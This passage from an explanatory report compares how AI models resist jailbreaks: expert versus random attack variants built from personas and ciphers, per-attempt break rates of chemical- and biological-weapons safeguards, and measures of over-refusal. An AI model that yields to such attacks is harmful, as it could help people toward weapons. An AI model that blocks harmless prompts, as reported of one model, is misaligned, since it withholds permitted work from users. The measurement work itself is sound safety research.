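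The random variants are more useful for choosing repairs. Because the researchers sampled most building blocks independently, they can estimate a block's effect by comparing variants with and without it. If an expert usually combines a persona with the same cipher, the effects of the two are hard to separate. The expert variants are better at showing how broadly an attack can work. They worked across three or more domains much more often, while most of the successful random variants worked in only one.

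### Newer models

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, has results for some of the models released since FAR.AI's July test. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. For chemical weapons, this was 5.7 percent for Gemini 4 Neon, 2.3 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol and 1.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, all released in November 2026. For biological weapons, the rates were 6.2, 3.3 and 2.9 percent respectively. In a public contest the same month, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3 to 11.4 percent across 24 models.

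These figures measure something different from FAR.AI's ranking, so they don't update it. A model that breaks on 2 percent of attempts may have no universal jailbreak, or it may have several that make up a small share of the attacks tested. Converting one measure into the other requires results for each attack.

Anyone choosing a model also needs to know how often it refuses harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would have no jailbreaks. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Fable 5's wider safety margin can block harmless prompts when its classifiers are unsure. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it complies with harmless ones, giving more weight to refusals. It tests commercial models through their developers' services and open models without additional safety classifiers.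 These conditions are unequal, but they match what an attacker would face, since anyone who runs an open model can leave the classifiers out.
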